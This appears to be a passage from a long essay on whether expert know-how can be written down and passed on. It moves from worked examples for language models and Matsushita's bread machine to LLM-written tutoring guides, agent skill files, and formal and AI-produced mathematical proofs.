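Worked examples seem to have lost much of their value for language models doing mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Xiang Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported that adding them did not improve the reasoning of strong recent models over a simple instruction to think step by step. The examples mainly affected the format of the answers, and the models largely ignored their content. DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, said that including a few examples consistently made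 results worse and advised people to describe the problem directly. This looks like the reversal in advanced learners, who stop benefiting from worked examples, since these models had already learned a great deal of mathematics in training. But the cause may be different, because nobody has shown that a model's attention is limited in the way a student's working memory is.

Examples should be more useful when they contain something the model could not have learned in training, such as how dark a crust one town's customers will accept. But models have had trouble working out the rule from such examples. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on records of games such as chess and blackjack in which the researchers had secretly changed some rules. Models that reasoned at length often did worse at finding the hidden rules than models that answered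 directly. GPT-4o likewise learned the ten vehicles and their labels faster without written reasoning.

In Zhang and Khattab's experiment, the advice that helped GPT-5.2 divide up problems both explained how the problems were built and included an invented example, so we can't tell which part helped. Most of the other evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at inferring rules from examples.

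### Testing cases against rules

Researchers could extend the chick experiment cheaply. They would need a few thousand pictures of something specialists can classify, such as moles on skin, with classifications that later checks have confirmed. Some beginners would get a one-page sheet, some an album of labelled pictures, and some both. Another group would practise for an hour a day for a month, with a correction after every guess. A tree of workers with fifteen minutes each would be able to open the sheet and the album through pointers. Everyone would then classify new pictures, and the researchers would score common and rare types separately. If the tree matched the people who had practised, even on the rare types, a collection of cases can replace practice. If it matched them only on the common types, most of its success probably came from the sheet.

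The same design would work for language models if the researchers invented the categories, so that no model could have read about them. They could vary the number of examples each copy of a model saw, and give some copies a rule sheet written by another copy that had seen every example. If copies with only the sheet scored lower than copies that had seen every example, the gap would show how much the copy that wrote the sheet had learned from the examples but failed to state.

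For handwork, a trial like Hong's would need two more groups, one with an experienced teacher in the room and another with the same teacher answering only in writing. The written group could send photographs, and both groups would get the same number of hours of help. The difference between their success rates would directly measure what being in the same room adds.

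## Writing down expert know-how in organisations

Managers have good reasons to want know-how in writing. An apprentice takes up a skilled person's time, so a company can't apprentice everyone who needs a skill to the few people who have it. When those people retire, the company also loses whatever they never explained. The best-known theory of how a company might write down its know-how comes from the Japanese management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi. Their book *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), which uses a bread machine as one of its main examples, made "tacit knowledge" a common phrase in business schools.

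### Kneading at the Osaka International Hotel

In the 1980s the Japanese electronics company Matsushita was developing an automatic home bread machine, but an early prototype made disappointing bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, suggested training with the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel, which was known for the best bread in the city. At first her loaves were quite unlike his, though they used the same ingredients. She later noticed that he was twisting the dough as well as stretching it.

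Neither of them could describe the technique systematically, and the rest of the team remained puzzled, so the company sent engineers to the hotel to knead and bake as well. The division chief said, "If the craftsmen cannot explain their skills, then the engineers should become craftsmen."

Tanaka came to describe the movement as a "twisting stretch". As the engineers worked, she told them to make the propeller that turned the dough move faster or more strongly. After a year of trial and error, they had added ribs inside the case. The ribs held the dough back as the propeller turned, which stretched it. The machine went on sale in 1987.

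Nonaka and Takeuchi thought that companies create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms, and they named four conversions.

| Conversion | Their name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit to tacit | Socialisation | Tanaka learns to knead by watching, copying and practising with the baker |
| Tacit to explicit | Externalisation | She puts the movement into words as a "twisting stretch" |
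| Explicit to explicit | Combination | The engineers combine her phrase with what they know about machinery to build a prototype |
| Explicit to tacit | Internalisation | Matsushita workers who have been told about shorter annual hours work them for a month to learn how they feel |

They thought a company repeats these conversions, each time starting from the problems left over from the last round. A question tree that extracts an expert's skill depends on externalisation, so it matters whether Tanaka really converted the baker's skill into words.

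### Did anyone convert the baker's skill?

Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, argued that a baker who describes how she kneads does not put all of her skill into words. Like Polanyi, he thought that if she turned her attention to the feeling in her hands, she would stop kneading and start thinking about kneading. Other management scholars had suggested that she could reflect on her skill afterwards and describe it then. Tsoukas replied that she would describe only the part that rules can state, and that she expresses the rest in the bread she makes.

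Tsoukas explained the usefulness of "twisting stretch" differently. The baker had taught Tanaka by drawing her attention to aspects of kneading, and talking to the engineers helped her notice how he had done it. The phrase then drew their attention to the same movement. This seems a good description of what happened, but it does little to undermine the idea that expertise can be extracted. The engineers needed to know what the machine should do to the dough, not how to knead like the baker, and a phrase that pointed them to the right movement could be enough.

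In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, the management scholar Stephen Gourlay doubted Nonaka's evidence. He pointed out that two of the four conversions, socialisation and combination, aren't conversions, because they move knowledge between people or documents without changing its form. To show externalisation, Nonaka would have needed evidence that designers held their ideas tacitly before they voiced them. Researchers can map what people believe before and after a conversation, but Nonaka and his colleagues reported no such test. Gourlay thought the bread machine was the only reasonably good evidence they had.

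Even in that story, it is unclear whether the problem was the bread's taste or the kneading. Gourlay held that taste depends on the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking, but not on kneading. The team made many other changes during development, so it may have credited the twist with an improvement that came from something else. If the problem was the kneading, copying the twist may well have mattered. But Gourlay thought the engineers had designed a new way to make bread rather than written down the baker's. People learned to fly without imitating birds, and British bakeries were already kneading large quantities of dough by machine in the 1940s.

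Harry Collins and Rodrigo Ribeiro (2007) tested the claim in *The bread-making machine* by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what people did each time. They concluded that the machine copies only the mechanical side of a few of a baker's actions. It succeeds because other people contribute things that a master baker would not need from anybody else. They called the machine a "social prosthesis". Like an artificial leg, it is useful only to someone who can do the rest of the work. The owner has to measure the ingredients, notice if something has gone wrong and know what a decent loaf is like.

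Written instructions depend on their readers in the same way. By Nonaka and Takeuchi's own account, people who had never touched dough found kneading so hard to understand that the engineers had to go and feel it. The phrase "twisting stretch" therefore worked as one of Polanyi's maxims, for readers who already had some grasp of the activity. Tanaka also stayed for months to assess the results. When she said "faster" or "stronger", she was judging one attempt, not describing a skill, so the engineers were consulting her at least as much as they were extracting her knowledge. Nobody knows whether they would have thought of the ribs from the phrase alone, without her feedback.

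### Knowledge that nobody paid to write down

Much unwritten know-how can be put into words, unlike the skill of kneading. Gourlay, in *‘Tacit knowledge’*, surveyed what researchers had called tacit knowledge and found examples of this. A foreman knew that dust in his factory was over the legal limit when he could no longer see the hands of a clock across the room. A retired worker knew where hazardous waste was buried. US Army personnel, asked by researchers to recall incidents that had taught them something, did so without apparent difficulty and mentioned lessons such as not contradicting a superior officer in public. Gourlay thought it misleading to call such knowledge tacit, because the people who had it could state it and those around them simply hadn't known it.

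Some of Nonaka's examples may be of the same kind as the foreman's clock. *Why Nonaka highlights tacit knowledge* separates implicit knowledge from tacit knowledge and finds much of the implicit kind in his theory, which it links to Japanese circumstances. Grandinetti (2014), in *The explicit dimension*, goes further and uses "tacit" only for knowledge that people developed consciously. By that definition, a habit the baker picked up without noticing would be unconscious, not tacit.

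The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that people often leave knowledge unwritten because writing it down would cost more than it is worth, rather than because it can't be written down. Most of the cost comes at the start, when somebody has to work out what matters and perhaps invent a vocabulary for it, and copies are cheap after that. So writing knowledge down is worth the cost when many people will use the text and the work won't change soon.

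Suppose a guide takes F hours to write, saves each newcomer s hours, and will have N readers before it goes out of date. It is worth writing only if

N × s > F

If a guide to a baker's methods takes 300 hours to write and saves each newcomer ten, it saves time overall only if more than 30 newcomers use it. A village bakery that hires three people a year and replaces its ovens every five years would have only fifteen readers before the guide went out of date, so it makes sense not to write one. A chain that hires a hundred people a year should have a manual. The skill is the same in both, but a visitor might conclude that it can't be put into words at the village bakery and can be fully written down at the chain.

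Cowan, David and Foray also described a "displaced codebook", a text that members of a group have learned so well that nobody opens it any more. An observer who sees no manual may think the group relies on knowledge that can't be written down, when its members all studied the same textbook.

This is a useful warning, but the economists' argument can explain any gap in the written record too easily, because one can always say that filling it would have cost too much. A fair test needs that cost to fall a long way. Language models have now provided something like this, because they can read hundreds of records of experts at work and draft a guide in minutes. If the economists are right, much more skill should turn up in writing, and it should help the people who read it. If Tsoukas is right, readers of these guides should still fall short of people who learned by doing the work.

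### An assistant trained on old support chats

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, examines what happened when a software company gave its customer-support staff an assistant built on a language model. It covers about 5,000 agents, who helped small businesses by text chat. Developers trained the assistant on the company's past chats, with information about which had gone well and which agents were the top performers. During a chat, it suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

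Agents with the assistant solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 per cent. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

These results suggest that the assistant passed on some of what the best agents did, without anyone asking them to explain it. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. During software outages, agents who had been using the assistant still did better than before they got it, so they seem to have learned something from its suggestions.

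But the study didn't compare its assistants, which were all trained on the company's chats, with a language model that had never seen them. The gains may therefore partly come from help that any good model gives, such as quickly drafting a polite and grammatical reply. The agents also got suggestions about the customer they were currently helping, not a general account of how to do the job. In a question tree, this would be like consulting a skilled worker on every case, which works only while she is available. The outages are the best evidence that the agents themselves learned some of the skill.

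### A guide inferred from tutors' replies

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to derive a general account from the records. They used text chats in which children aged about six to eleven made mistakes in mathematics. In one, a novice tutor said that Mike had four cookies and ate three, and the child answered that he had ten left. The tutor called it a good try and awarded a point. An expert who later saw the chat suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

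Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these chats, each with the novice's reply and the expert's, and asked it to extract the thinking process of expert teachers. It produced a guide with eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. Cho and colleagues compared this guide with one that other researchers had made from cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors. The interview guide has three steps: working out what type of error the child made, choosing a strategy from a list, and identifying the intention behind it.

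In the main experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics read one of several guides, or none, and then each replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap is the expert's average score minus the novice's, so a negative number means the novices scored higher.

| What the novices read | Gap | 95 per cent interval |
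|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| Guide from interviews with tutors | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| Guide GPT-4o wrote without seeing any chats | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| Guide GPT-4o inferred from the chats, limited to three steps | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| Guide GPT-4o inferred from the chats, with no limit | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

The unrestricted guide from the chats narrowed the gap by 0.517 points more than the interview guide did, a statistically significant difference. The intervals are wide, at about 1.4 points each, and overlap heavily, but the groups share much of the uncertainty because Cho and colleagues compared them all with the same experts. Requiring three steps removed the chat guide's advantage.

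The details cast doubt on Cho and colleagues' view that this confirms Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Most of the extra gain was in caring, where the difference was 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness was not significant, and it can have been only about 0.2, since the overall score averages the two. Praise for the child's effort comes near the top of the eight-step guide, as an instruction that anyone can follow. About 60 per cent of the replies from people who read this guide began with something like "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent from people who read the guide GPT-4o had written without the chats.

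The tutors did mention encouragement, but a beginner could easily overlook it in the interview guide, where "Encourage the student" is one entry in a long list of strategies and "Motivate the student" is one entry in a list of intentions. Interviews can miss much of what experts do, but here the problem seems to have been how the researchers arranged what the tutors told them. A list of options may be more useful to someone who studies teaching than to someone about to reply to a child.

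The measure also favours simple instructions. A model asked whether a reply is caring will probably give a higher score to one that opens with praise. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of 40 replies, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Scores from another company's model showed a similar pattern. But nobody measured whether a child learned anything, because the chats had ended long before. Each group of novices read a single guide (chosen from ten versions if GPT-4o wrote it), so the experiment compared particular texts rather than ways of producing them.

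In a separate study, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies, using the various guides. Without a guide, it scored within about 0.04 points of the expert tutors on a measure that also counted how human a reply sounded. Either the scale misses much of what experts know or the experts did not put much effort into these replies. Ordinary tips on correcting students, taken from two university teaching websites, worked about as well overall as the guide from the chats. That guide produced more useful replies than either set of tips, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, so it probably contained something specific to mathematics. No novice read the tips, which are free and might have helped novices almost as much as the guide.

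There is better evidence that the chats contributed something. When GPT-4o saw only one to three of them, its guides led to weaker and less consistent replies. Quality rose as it saw more chats and then levelled off, which suggests that they contained a fairly small number of useful patterns. Guides written by Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, did not improve its replies.

Gourlay distinguished the knowledge behind a person's actions from the rules an observer can infer by watching. GPT-4o's eight steps are inferred rules, and the tutors may never have followed them. Gourlay thought such rules could still let other people reproduce a skill, and he mentioned that countries other than the United States had developed nuclear weapons partly by studying records and experimenting. A question tree rebuilds a skill in the same way, so its rules have to work, whether or not any expert uses them.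 A guide's usefulness therefore isn't evidence that its author has discovered what the expert knew.

### Instruction files for AI agents

Developers also write down know-how for AI agents in skill files, which contain instructions and sometimes code. An agent opens a skill file when a task calls for it. SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark, tested whether these files help on 86 tasks from 11 fields, with programs checking the results. Seven combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks without a skill file, with one curated by people, and with one the model had written for itself beforehand.

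The curated files raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points. The gain was less than 5 points in software engineering and more than 50 in health care, and the files made results worse on 16 of the tasks. Files the models wrote for themselves did not help on average. Files that covered a few things did better than comprehensive ones.

The models in SkillsBench wrote instructions from what they already knew, whereas GPT-4o wrote its best guide in the tutoring experiment from hundreds of examples of experts at work. This difference helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether people or models write better instructions. The guide GPT-4o wrote without examples did no better than the interviews. Zhang and Khattab's advice on splitting problems also came from records, in their case of failed attempts. A model that writes down only what it already knows gives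 a copy of itself little new information, and the same would be true of a tree in which every worker has the same background.

The differences between fields fit this explanation. Models are trained on a lot of text about software, so a file on the subject may mostly repeat what was in their training data. Health care tasks may depend more on particular procedures and formats that a model can't infer. The results alone don't prove this, because the fields also differ in how hard the tasks are and how well the files suit them. People who choose a file for a known task can pick one that fits it, while an office worker has to use whatever manual exists.

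### Separating the text from its reader

These studies measured how well readers performed with a text, and each result depends on what the readers already knew. The engineers who received Tanaka's phrase had kneaded dough. The novice tutors could do the children's arithmetic and had heard people encourage one another all their lives. The support agents worked for the company whose chats had trained the assistant. If a sentence such as "acknowledge the child's effort" improves a tutor's work, it may have reminded the tutor of something they could already do. That is useful, but it is little evidence of whether a text can pass on a skill to someone who lacks it.

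A better tutoring experiment would compare several kinds of guide, all of the same length and layout. Some would contain only general tips. Teachers would write others after careful interviews, and a model would infer the rest from records of experts. Each kind would include at least ten guides by different authors, so that one badly arranged text couldn't determine the result. The researchers would also have the model write a set from the same records with the labels "novice" and "expert" swapped. If those guides helped as much as the others, the model would have been using its general knowledge of teaching rather than the experts' records.

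Real children would then get the replies and be tested the next day on whether they could solve a similar problem on their own. The readers should include complete beginners and people with a year's experience. Results with the general tips would show how much any sensible advice helps each group, and any further improvement from the other guides would be the experts' contribution.

Settling the dispute between the economists and Tsoukas needs a different experiment, in which researchers vary how much they spend on writing. They could pay bakers and interviewers for 10, 100 and 1,000 hours to produce three versions of a guide, and give each version to a new group of beginners with the same ovens and flour. Another group would spend the same training time with a baker. If the readers' bread improved as the writing budget rose, until it matched the bread of the group taught by a baker, cost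 would have been the obstacle. If it levelled off at a lower standard while the guide kept growing, that would suggest the bakers could show something they couldn't write down.

A version for AI agents would be cheaper. Researchers could invent a company with unusual procedures, so that no model could have read about them, and record a trained person doing the work. One copy of a model would write a skill file from those records, and the trained person would write another. Fresh copies would then attempt new cases with the model's file, the person's file, the full records or none of these. If the copies with the full records did much better than those with either file, the records would contain know-how that neither writer had written down.

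## Do written proofs pass on mathematical understanding?

If written steps can pass on expertise in any field, they should be able to in mathematics, because a proof is supposed to give every reason that matters, and a reader can check each step without trusting the author. A guide to baking, by contrast, may omit something important without its author or readers noticing.

A reader can check a proof without fully understanding the result. Suppose she reads that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², so that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. She can check this by noting that it holds for *n* = 1 and that going from *n*² to (*n* + 1)² always adds 2*n* + 1, the next odd number. She can also use the result without any proof, for example to find that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 10,000. She understands it better if she pictures a square of dots growing by one L-shaped border at a time.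 She might then imagine a cube growing in the same way and find that 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, although the original statement is not about cubes.

### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof is written in an exact language, and each step follows from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. Mathematicians often skip steps they expect readers to fill in, but a Lean proof has to include them.

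A Lean proof can still mislead its readers if the software has a fault. The security company Trail of Bits described one in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026). The fault made Lean mark a bogus proof as correct, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Running a proof through a separately written checker reduces this risk.

The statement may also not mean what readers think it means. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, discuss a theorem that a certain complicated quantity is always zero. If somebody had defined that quantity as zero, Lean would accept a trivial proof. They guard against this with short examples that show the definitions behaving as a mathematician would expect. The examples are good evidence, but they point out that nobody can formally prove that a definition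 matches the idea in a mathematician's head. Polanyi made much the same point about applying general words to particular things.

### Thurston's two fields

William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that proving theorems was only part of a mathematician's job. He argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly.

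Thurston's main example was the derivative, which measures how fast one quantity changes with another. A person can think of it as the slope of a line touching a curve, the speed at one instant, what the curve looks like under stronger and stronger microscopes, or a rule for manipulating symbols that turns *x*³ into 3*x*². Thurston listed seven such ways, then added a very abstract one as number 37 to show that the list could go on. He remembered working to absorb each one and reconcile it with the others. He thought the differences between them start to disappear when people turn them into precise definitions. A student who has read only the formal definition is missing nothing logically, but she may not think of a derivative when she sees a steep hill.

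Thurston said that a specialist can often explain a new proof to another in the same field in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a lecture, and as a paper it takes 15 or 20 pages, which other specialists need hours or days to read. People who are talking can draw, gesture and concentrate on whatever the listener finds difficult. But talking works much less well between fields. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand them. Other parts were quick for the analysts and slow for the topologists, and some would have taken everyone there more than an hour.

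He also compared two fields he had worked in. The first was foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several major theorems and published the most important in the usual style, for readers who shared his background. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, although he thought many good questions remained.

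He then moved to three-dimensional manifolds, which are spaces that look like ordinary space close up but may have an unusual overall shape. This time he put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. He gave many talks, sent notes to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish proofs of all his results. Many mathematicians learned to work in the field, and it thrived.

These are one man's memories of two fields that differed in other ways. Thurston himself thought that people had left foliations partly because they expected him to get the credit for any important theorem. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was also defending his own work, which the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised as too speculative, and that people who quote him often forget this. In their reply, *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn praised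 his account of understanding but said he had avoided their main concern, that authors should be honest about what they have proved and that the written record should eventually contain the proof.

The second field also depended heavily on writing, in the form of Thurston's notes. He tried to put his real thoughts into them, and readers found them inspiring, though one group might spend three weeks of its seminar on the details of a single section. His experience is therefore better evidence against conventional research papers than against writing in general.

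### Before and after rigour

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, divides a mathematical education into three stages. Students begin with examples and rough intuitions, such as the idea that a derivative is a slope. They then learn to work precisely, and redo calculus with exact definitions. Later they return to intuition, but can now turn it into a rigorous argument when needed. According to M-Phi's *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), they ideally reach this last stage by the end of graduate school. Tao's mature mathematician resembles the Dreyfuses' expert, but still uses the rules to test intuitions.

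Tao notes in *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs* that an argument by someone at the last stage may contain several small errors and still be sound overall, which can puzzle readers at earlier stages. This could cause trouble in a question tree where each worker checks one line. A worker whose line contains an error will correctly report it, but an experienced reader would see what the author meant and carry on.

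Universities mainly teach the last stage by giving students supervisors and, as *A Tale of Two Rigours* puts it, "hoping that something rubs off". Some authors have tried to teach it in writing. The essay mentions Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which presents the history of a proof as a classroom argument, and a short novel by the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

The logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad describes mathematical understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can fill in missing details, outline the argument, identify the step that contains the new idea, explain where the proof uses each assumption and what would go wrong without that assumption, and adapt the method to other problems. Like Ryle's account of know-how, this description may leave out the feeling of seeing why something is true, but it gives an examiner something to test.

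The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that instantly tells mathematicians whether any given statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians get their methods and concepts from proofs, and the oracle would supply no proofs.

### Proving one lemma at a time

Peter Scholze, a German Fields medallist, and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem that would let mathematicians use algebraic methods on problems about the real numbers. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem, but he found the proof too complicated to hold in his head, saying he had been "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'". In December 2020 he asked for help checking it in the proof assistant Lean. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists joined the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The Lean community's *Completion of the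 Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) reports that they finished on 14 July 2022.

Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led the work, describe how the group divided it:

1. Someone wrote down a statement the project needed and put the word "sorry" where its proof should go.
2. Everyone else could start relying on the statement immediately.
3. Other contributors split the missing proof into smaller statements, each with its own "sorry".
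4. People replaced these placeholders with proofs, usually in the areas they knew best.

Commelin and Topaz say that contributors no longer needed to remember, or even understand, the project as a whole. This closely resembles Ought's tree, and Lean removes one of the tree's worst problems, because it rejects a wrong proof before anyone can build on it. Lean also identifies every proof that breaks when somebody changes a definition. But the contributors were formalizing a proof that Scholze and Clausen had already found, and they brought years of training to their parts of it.

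Scholze wrote in a June 2021 blog post that he had not understood why his argument worked when he set the challenge. The team had to formalise a lot of convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents, and this made him realise that the key step turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. Writing a proof out in tiny steps can therefore improve someone's understanding of it. But Scholze already knew the proof better than almost anyone and was following the whole project. A contributor who proved one lemma might have learned little about why the theorem was true.

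Lean also makes it easy to use a result without understanding it. Once Lean has checked a proof, later proofs can rely on the statement but can't use anything inside the proof. This works well when the statement is all anyone needs. Commelin and Topaz mention a technique in combinatorics that proves results about complicated networks by reducing them to connected ones. Mathematicians vary it so much that no single theorem seems to cover every use, so anyone applying it to a new problem has to know how the earlier proofs worked.

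### A long proof in dispute

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about sums of whole numbers with no common factor, such as 1 + 8 = 9. The primes that divide these three numbers are 2 and 3, and their product is 6. It is unusual for the sum, here 9, to be larger than this product. If *r* is the product of the different primes dividing *a*, *b* and *c*, then for any ε greater than zero, the conjecture says that only finitely many sums *a* + *b* = *c* satisfy

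c > r¹⁺ᵋ

Mochizuki based his proof on a large theory of his own, with its own vocabulary. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) gives the proof as an example of one that only a handful of people can verify or understand.

Scholze and another German mathematician, Jakob Stix, spent a week discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018. They concluded that one step in the third paper did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating certain objects as identical when the theory has to keep them distinct. A journal based at his institute published the papers in 2021, but many number theorists still don't accept the proof.

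If Mochizuki is right, two very able mathematicians failed to pick up his way of thinking from 500 pages and a week of conversation. If Scholze and Stix are right, there was no valid argument to pick up. Outsiders struggle to tell which explanation is correct, because they can't tell who has understood the proof without knowing whether it works. Collins found the same circle in disputes about experiments. A complete proof in Lean would settle the matter for people who accept the definitions, even if they never understood the theory. But someone would have to spell out the disputed step in enough detail for Lean to check it, and a failed attempt would not show that the step can't be formalized.

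### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. That autumn, Thurston used the proof as an example of how mathematicians judge proofs, because experts had accepted its main ideas before anyone could check the details. A reviewer's question had already exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair with help from Richard Taylor. The experts' trust in the general approach turned out to be justified, but they could not have found the gap from the main ideas alone.

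In August 2026 a group of AI agents wrote a complete Lean version of the proof in 11 days. Anthropic, whose model Claude ran the agents, reports that the result has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of one another's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores each statement separately in a shared graph and links it to the statements it depends on. The agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. They also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones.

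This project is probably the most impressive example so far of many workers completing intellectual work through written pieces. *Prove2Me* (2026), the paper describing the platform, says that people can contribute without expertise in Lean or the underlying mathematics because their AI agents write the proofs. But the agents had a published proof to follow and a model that had learned much mathematics in training. Like the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the project shows how well people or models can divide up a proof once they know its main argument.

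Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an agent rereading the finished statements for one important part of the proof, about five hours after the agents had proved it. A human reviewer had commented on which of two arguments by the mathematician Barry Mazur they had used. The agent worked out that they had followed his 1977 argument rather than the 1978 one, which it thought was usually cited. Each piece was already correct, but somebody still had to read them together to say what the argument was, which suggests that a correct proof can lack an overview.

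### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, in October 2026, published 722 of its manuscripts, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days later that 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regarded as normal for research at this level.

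A Lean proof doesn't always help people understand the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that its Lean proof did not match the written one. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper might therefore have learned an argument that no computer had checked.

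Mathematicians' reactions to the manuscripts differed according to what they already knew and what they wanted from the results.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that a technique he sometimes uses appears in the solutions to two problems that could hardly be further apart. The technique replaces a geometric space with a layered object from another branch of mathematics. He had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which also appears in the solutions. He called the solutions deeply creative.

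The number theorist Dongryul Kim could use a result without understanding it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture removed some technical difficulties from his work. He didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that some of the ideas were outstanding but the papers were badly written.

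These complaints may reflect poor exposition, which better writing could fix, more than the limits of writing. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, said that the AI proofs she had examined bury their ideas and that people now need to make them clearer. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of a *Guardian* article, quotes her alongside Geordie Williamson, who compared two other results obtained with AI. In July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about reversing certain algebraic formulas, showed mathematicians that they had been approaching it wrongly, and they soon understood it. A month later came a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s with a special pattern, but with no indication of how it had been achieved.

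The gap between checking and understanding grew in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about how prime numbers are distributed, that he had produced with Claude. The Lean version has 17 million lines, or roughly 250,000 pages. According to 72news.ru, researchers verified it within days. They presumably did this by computer, since a person reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years. For now, the mathematicians trying to understand the proof are in almost the position Rav described, because they know the answer but still have to find the methods that led to it somewhere in the text.

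Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks the methods are worth recovering. He wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them.

Sauer's example counts against the view that mathematical technique spreads only through conversation. A model used his technique on problems far from his own, and it probably learned the technique from written mathematics, though we don't know how much practice in solving problems also contributed. Thurston's claims were about people, who read far less than a model does.

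### What a question tree needs

A tree may be able to answer a question such as whether a known proof is correct without any worker understanding the whole argument. Lean can check the steps, and workers can use lemmas they couldn't have proved themselves. People must check that the statement at the top means what they intended, but this takes much less understanding than the proof does.

Finding a proof is harder, because it takes ideas like the algebra student's suspicion about the smallest step. Avigad would count that suspicion as understanding, because the student can use it on other problems. OpenAI's results don't show that a tree can produce such ideas. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, and Leech and colleagues think this rules out thousands of agents. The model also had a great deal of mathematical training before it saw the problems.

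Researchers could test directly whether a written proof passes on understanding. They would choose about twenty recent results with Lean proofs and ask specialists to write a follow-up problem for each. The theorem itself should not solve the follow-up, but a variation on its method should, as the picture of the growing square helps with cubes. Graduate students who had not seen the results would then get different materials:

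- the theorem alone
- the theorem and its Lean proof
- the theorem and the model's paper
- the theorem and a version of the paper rewritten by a specialist
- the rewritten paper and an hour of conversation with the specialist
- the rewritten paper and an hour of written questions to the specialist

Every student would look for a mistake planted in an altered copy of the proof, solve a problem by applying the theorem, and try the follow-up. Results from the students given only the theorem would show how often people can solve the follow-up without seeing the method. If students given the model's paper did no better, the paper would have given them only a fact to use. If the rewritten paper helped, the problem would have been the exposition. The more an hour of conversation helped compared with an hour of written questions, the stronger the support would be for Thurston's view of talk.

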